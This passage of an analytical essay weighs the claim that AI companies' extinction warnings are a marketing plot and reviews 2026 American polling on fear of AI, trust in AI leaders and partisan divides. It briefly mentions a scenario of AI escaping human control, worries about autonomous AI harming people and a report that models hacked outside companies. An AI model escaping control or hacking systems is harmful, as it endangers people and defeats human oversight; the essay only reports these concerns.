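In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) says it is clearly false that companies warn of extinction to make their products look impressive, to distract people from present harms, or to obtain rules that only large companies can meet. He has a stake in the argument because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control.

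He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the result is hard to explain as marketing. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, though he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

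People who give up so much to warn others ought to be more believable than people who gain by warning. A resignation can also bring fame, and LeCun may be right. But if commercial interest produced the warnings, people who gave up their shares should sound calmer than people who kept theirs, and they don't.

Alexander also argues that some company leaders held these views before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked about persuading rival developers to cooperate on safety. This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell shares, but it can't show that other leaders are equally sincere or that money has no influence on when and how he speaks.

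The third point is that such plots would be very stupid. An advertisement that makes people want the product stopped is certainly a poor one, and by mid-September 48 per cent of Americans thought AI was already good enough and wanted development paused. But these companies' income depends more on investors and corporate customers than on public opinion, and those groups may interpret the same warning differently.

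Alexander refutes the claim that companies invented the danger, but he leaves Serazio's argument mostly unrefuted. Serazio concedes that the risks may be real and asks only that people notice who benefits from talk about them. A cautious reader can accept both arguments. She should give little weight to extinction warnings in a company's advertising and more to the same warnings from someone who has left the company. She has the least reason to suspect a commercial motive in academics who never worked for one.

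### What Americans believed in autumn 2026

Pollsters tested the public's reaction within days of Coxon's resignation. Public First ran the first poll for Politico, surveying 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

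In the same poll, about half of the respondents believed that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it. Another 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, which is the suspicion that writers such as Serazio describe.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot.

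Since these two groups made up 73 and 74 per cent of Americans, at least 47 per cent must have been both concerned and distrustful of the leaders. If the two opinions were unrelated, the figure would be about 54 per cent. Allowing for a few points of sampling error, around half the country shared the fear that company leaders had been voicing and did not trust them.

This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people must trust a speaker before they accept a warning. Many people may have come to fear AI on their own, from films or from using it. Others may regard a company's warning as an admission, which people can believe from someone they distrust. Distrust of the companies can even make the danger seem worse, because it means believing that untrustworthy people are in charge of AI. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of adults thought AI companies were encouraging people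 to use AI to increase the companies' own power.

Other polls that autumn found broad support for restraint, but less for stopping AI development altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than end it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted on 24 to 28 September. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

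The public's worries did not always match the experts'. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares write mainly about the danger from autonomous AI, while Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had emphasised harm by people using AI.

Fear of AI also doesn't make it a political priority. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the September warnings. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, only about 2 per cent did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected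 extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else, which is hardly a difference after rounding.

These voters may still care about AI, since a question that allows only two answers leaves out many things that matter to people. Some may also see no point in voting on a danger that neither party seems able to handle. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Witte expected this kind of helplessness to turn people away from a warning. Jain thinks opinion could move quickly once voters see harm in their own lives.

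### Questions asked more than once

These polls don't show that fear of extinction rose from 27 per cent in June to 73 per cent in September, because they asked different questions. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, and Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about a potential threat. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent could sensibly answer no to the first and yes to the second. The "now" in Landymore's headline also implies a change, but the headline relies on a single Politico poll, which can't show one.

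Pollsters have asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two later figures.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Position among the warnings |
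|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Just after the open letter on a pause |
| November 2023 | 43% | Six months after the extinction statement |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | Before the first full International AI Safety Report |
| March 2025 | 37% | Two months after that report |
| June 2025 | 43% | Before the Yudkowsky and Soares book |

Concern was slightly lower after the extinction statement than before it, and fell further over the next year. It then rose by six points in the spring of 2025, when none of the four warnings appeared. The statement may still have had an effect, because concern might have fallen faster without it, and the April 2023 figure may have been unusually high after the open letter. Britain seems to have been different. Another survey by YouGov (2023), which had asked the question for six years, found a ten-point rise in the share of people naming AI as a top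 threat to human survival, but ChatGPT had also become famous during that period.

A comment on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that "how concerned" is ambiguous, because some people may answer according to how likely they think extinction is and others according to how terrible it would be. The trend is still informative if people interpret the question the same way each year, but 43 per cent being concerned does not mean that 43 per cent expect extinction.

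By September 2026 concern about AI had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) reports that the share of liberals concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

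Outspoken experts are probably not to blame for this, since they had not endorsed a party and President Trump had been dismissing the danger. Some of the realignment also came before Coxon's resignation. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024, but by August 2026 Republicans were the more confident party. Overall confidence barely moved from 46 per cent. An expert who gives the same warning in the same tone in 2026 as in 2023 may therefore sound more partisan.

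Opinion about everyday harm followed a slightly different pattern. It had soured months before Coxon's posts and the company leaders' warnings, and did not detectably worsen after them. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year. In September, after the warnings, the share was 53 per cent. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share expecting more harm than good in education had also risen by March, from 54 to 64 per cent.

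### Why polls cannot isolate tone

The events of September 2026 came too close together for any poll to separate their effects. Coxon posted on 8 September. On the same day, OpenAI briefed reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it was training a much more powerful one. People had recently learned that models had hacked outside companies. Within the week, Amodei called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, with support from Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Trump disagreed in public, and an election campaign was under way. The Politico poll began on 13 September, after most of this had happened.

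People were also watching AI improve. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI drives a car worse than a person fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who think it gives worse financial advice fell by six. Someone who sees this progress might worry more without hearing an expert's warning. Progress also gives experts more reason to sound alarmed, so public opinion and experts' tone could change together even if neither affected the other.

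A pollster with a survey already in progress on 8 September could narrow this down by comparing people who answered just before Coxon's posts with people who answered just after. Even a clear difference would reflect the whole news story, including Coxon's inside knowledge and his colleagues' replies. To isolate the effect of his tone, researchers would have to show randomly chosen people either his posts or a calmer version with the same facts, attribute both to the same resigning researcher, and ask what they thought of him.

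None of the polls described here asked about him. Quinnipiac asked whether people trusted the leaders of AI companies, and Politico asked whether those leaders were sincere. Coxon, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares do not run AI companies, and a person who distrusts Altman might trust all four or none.
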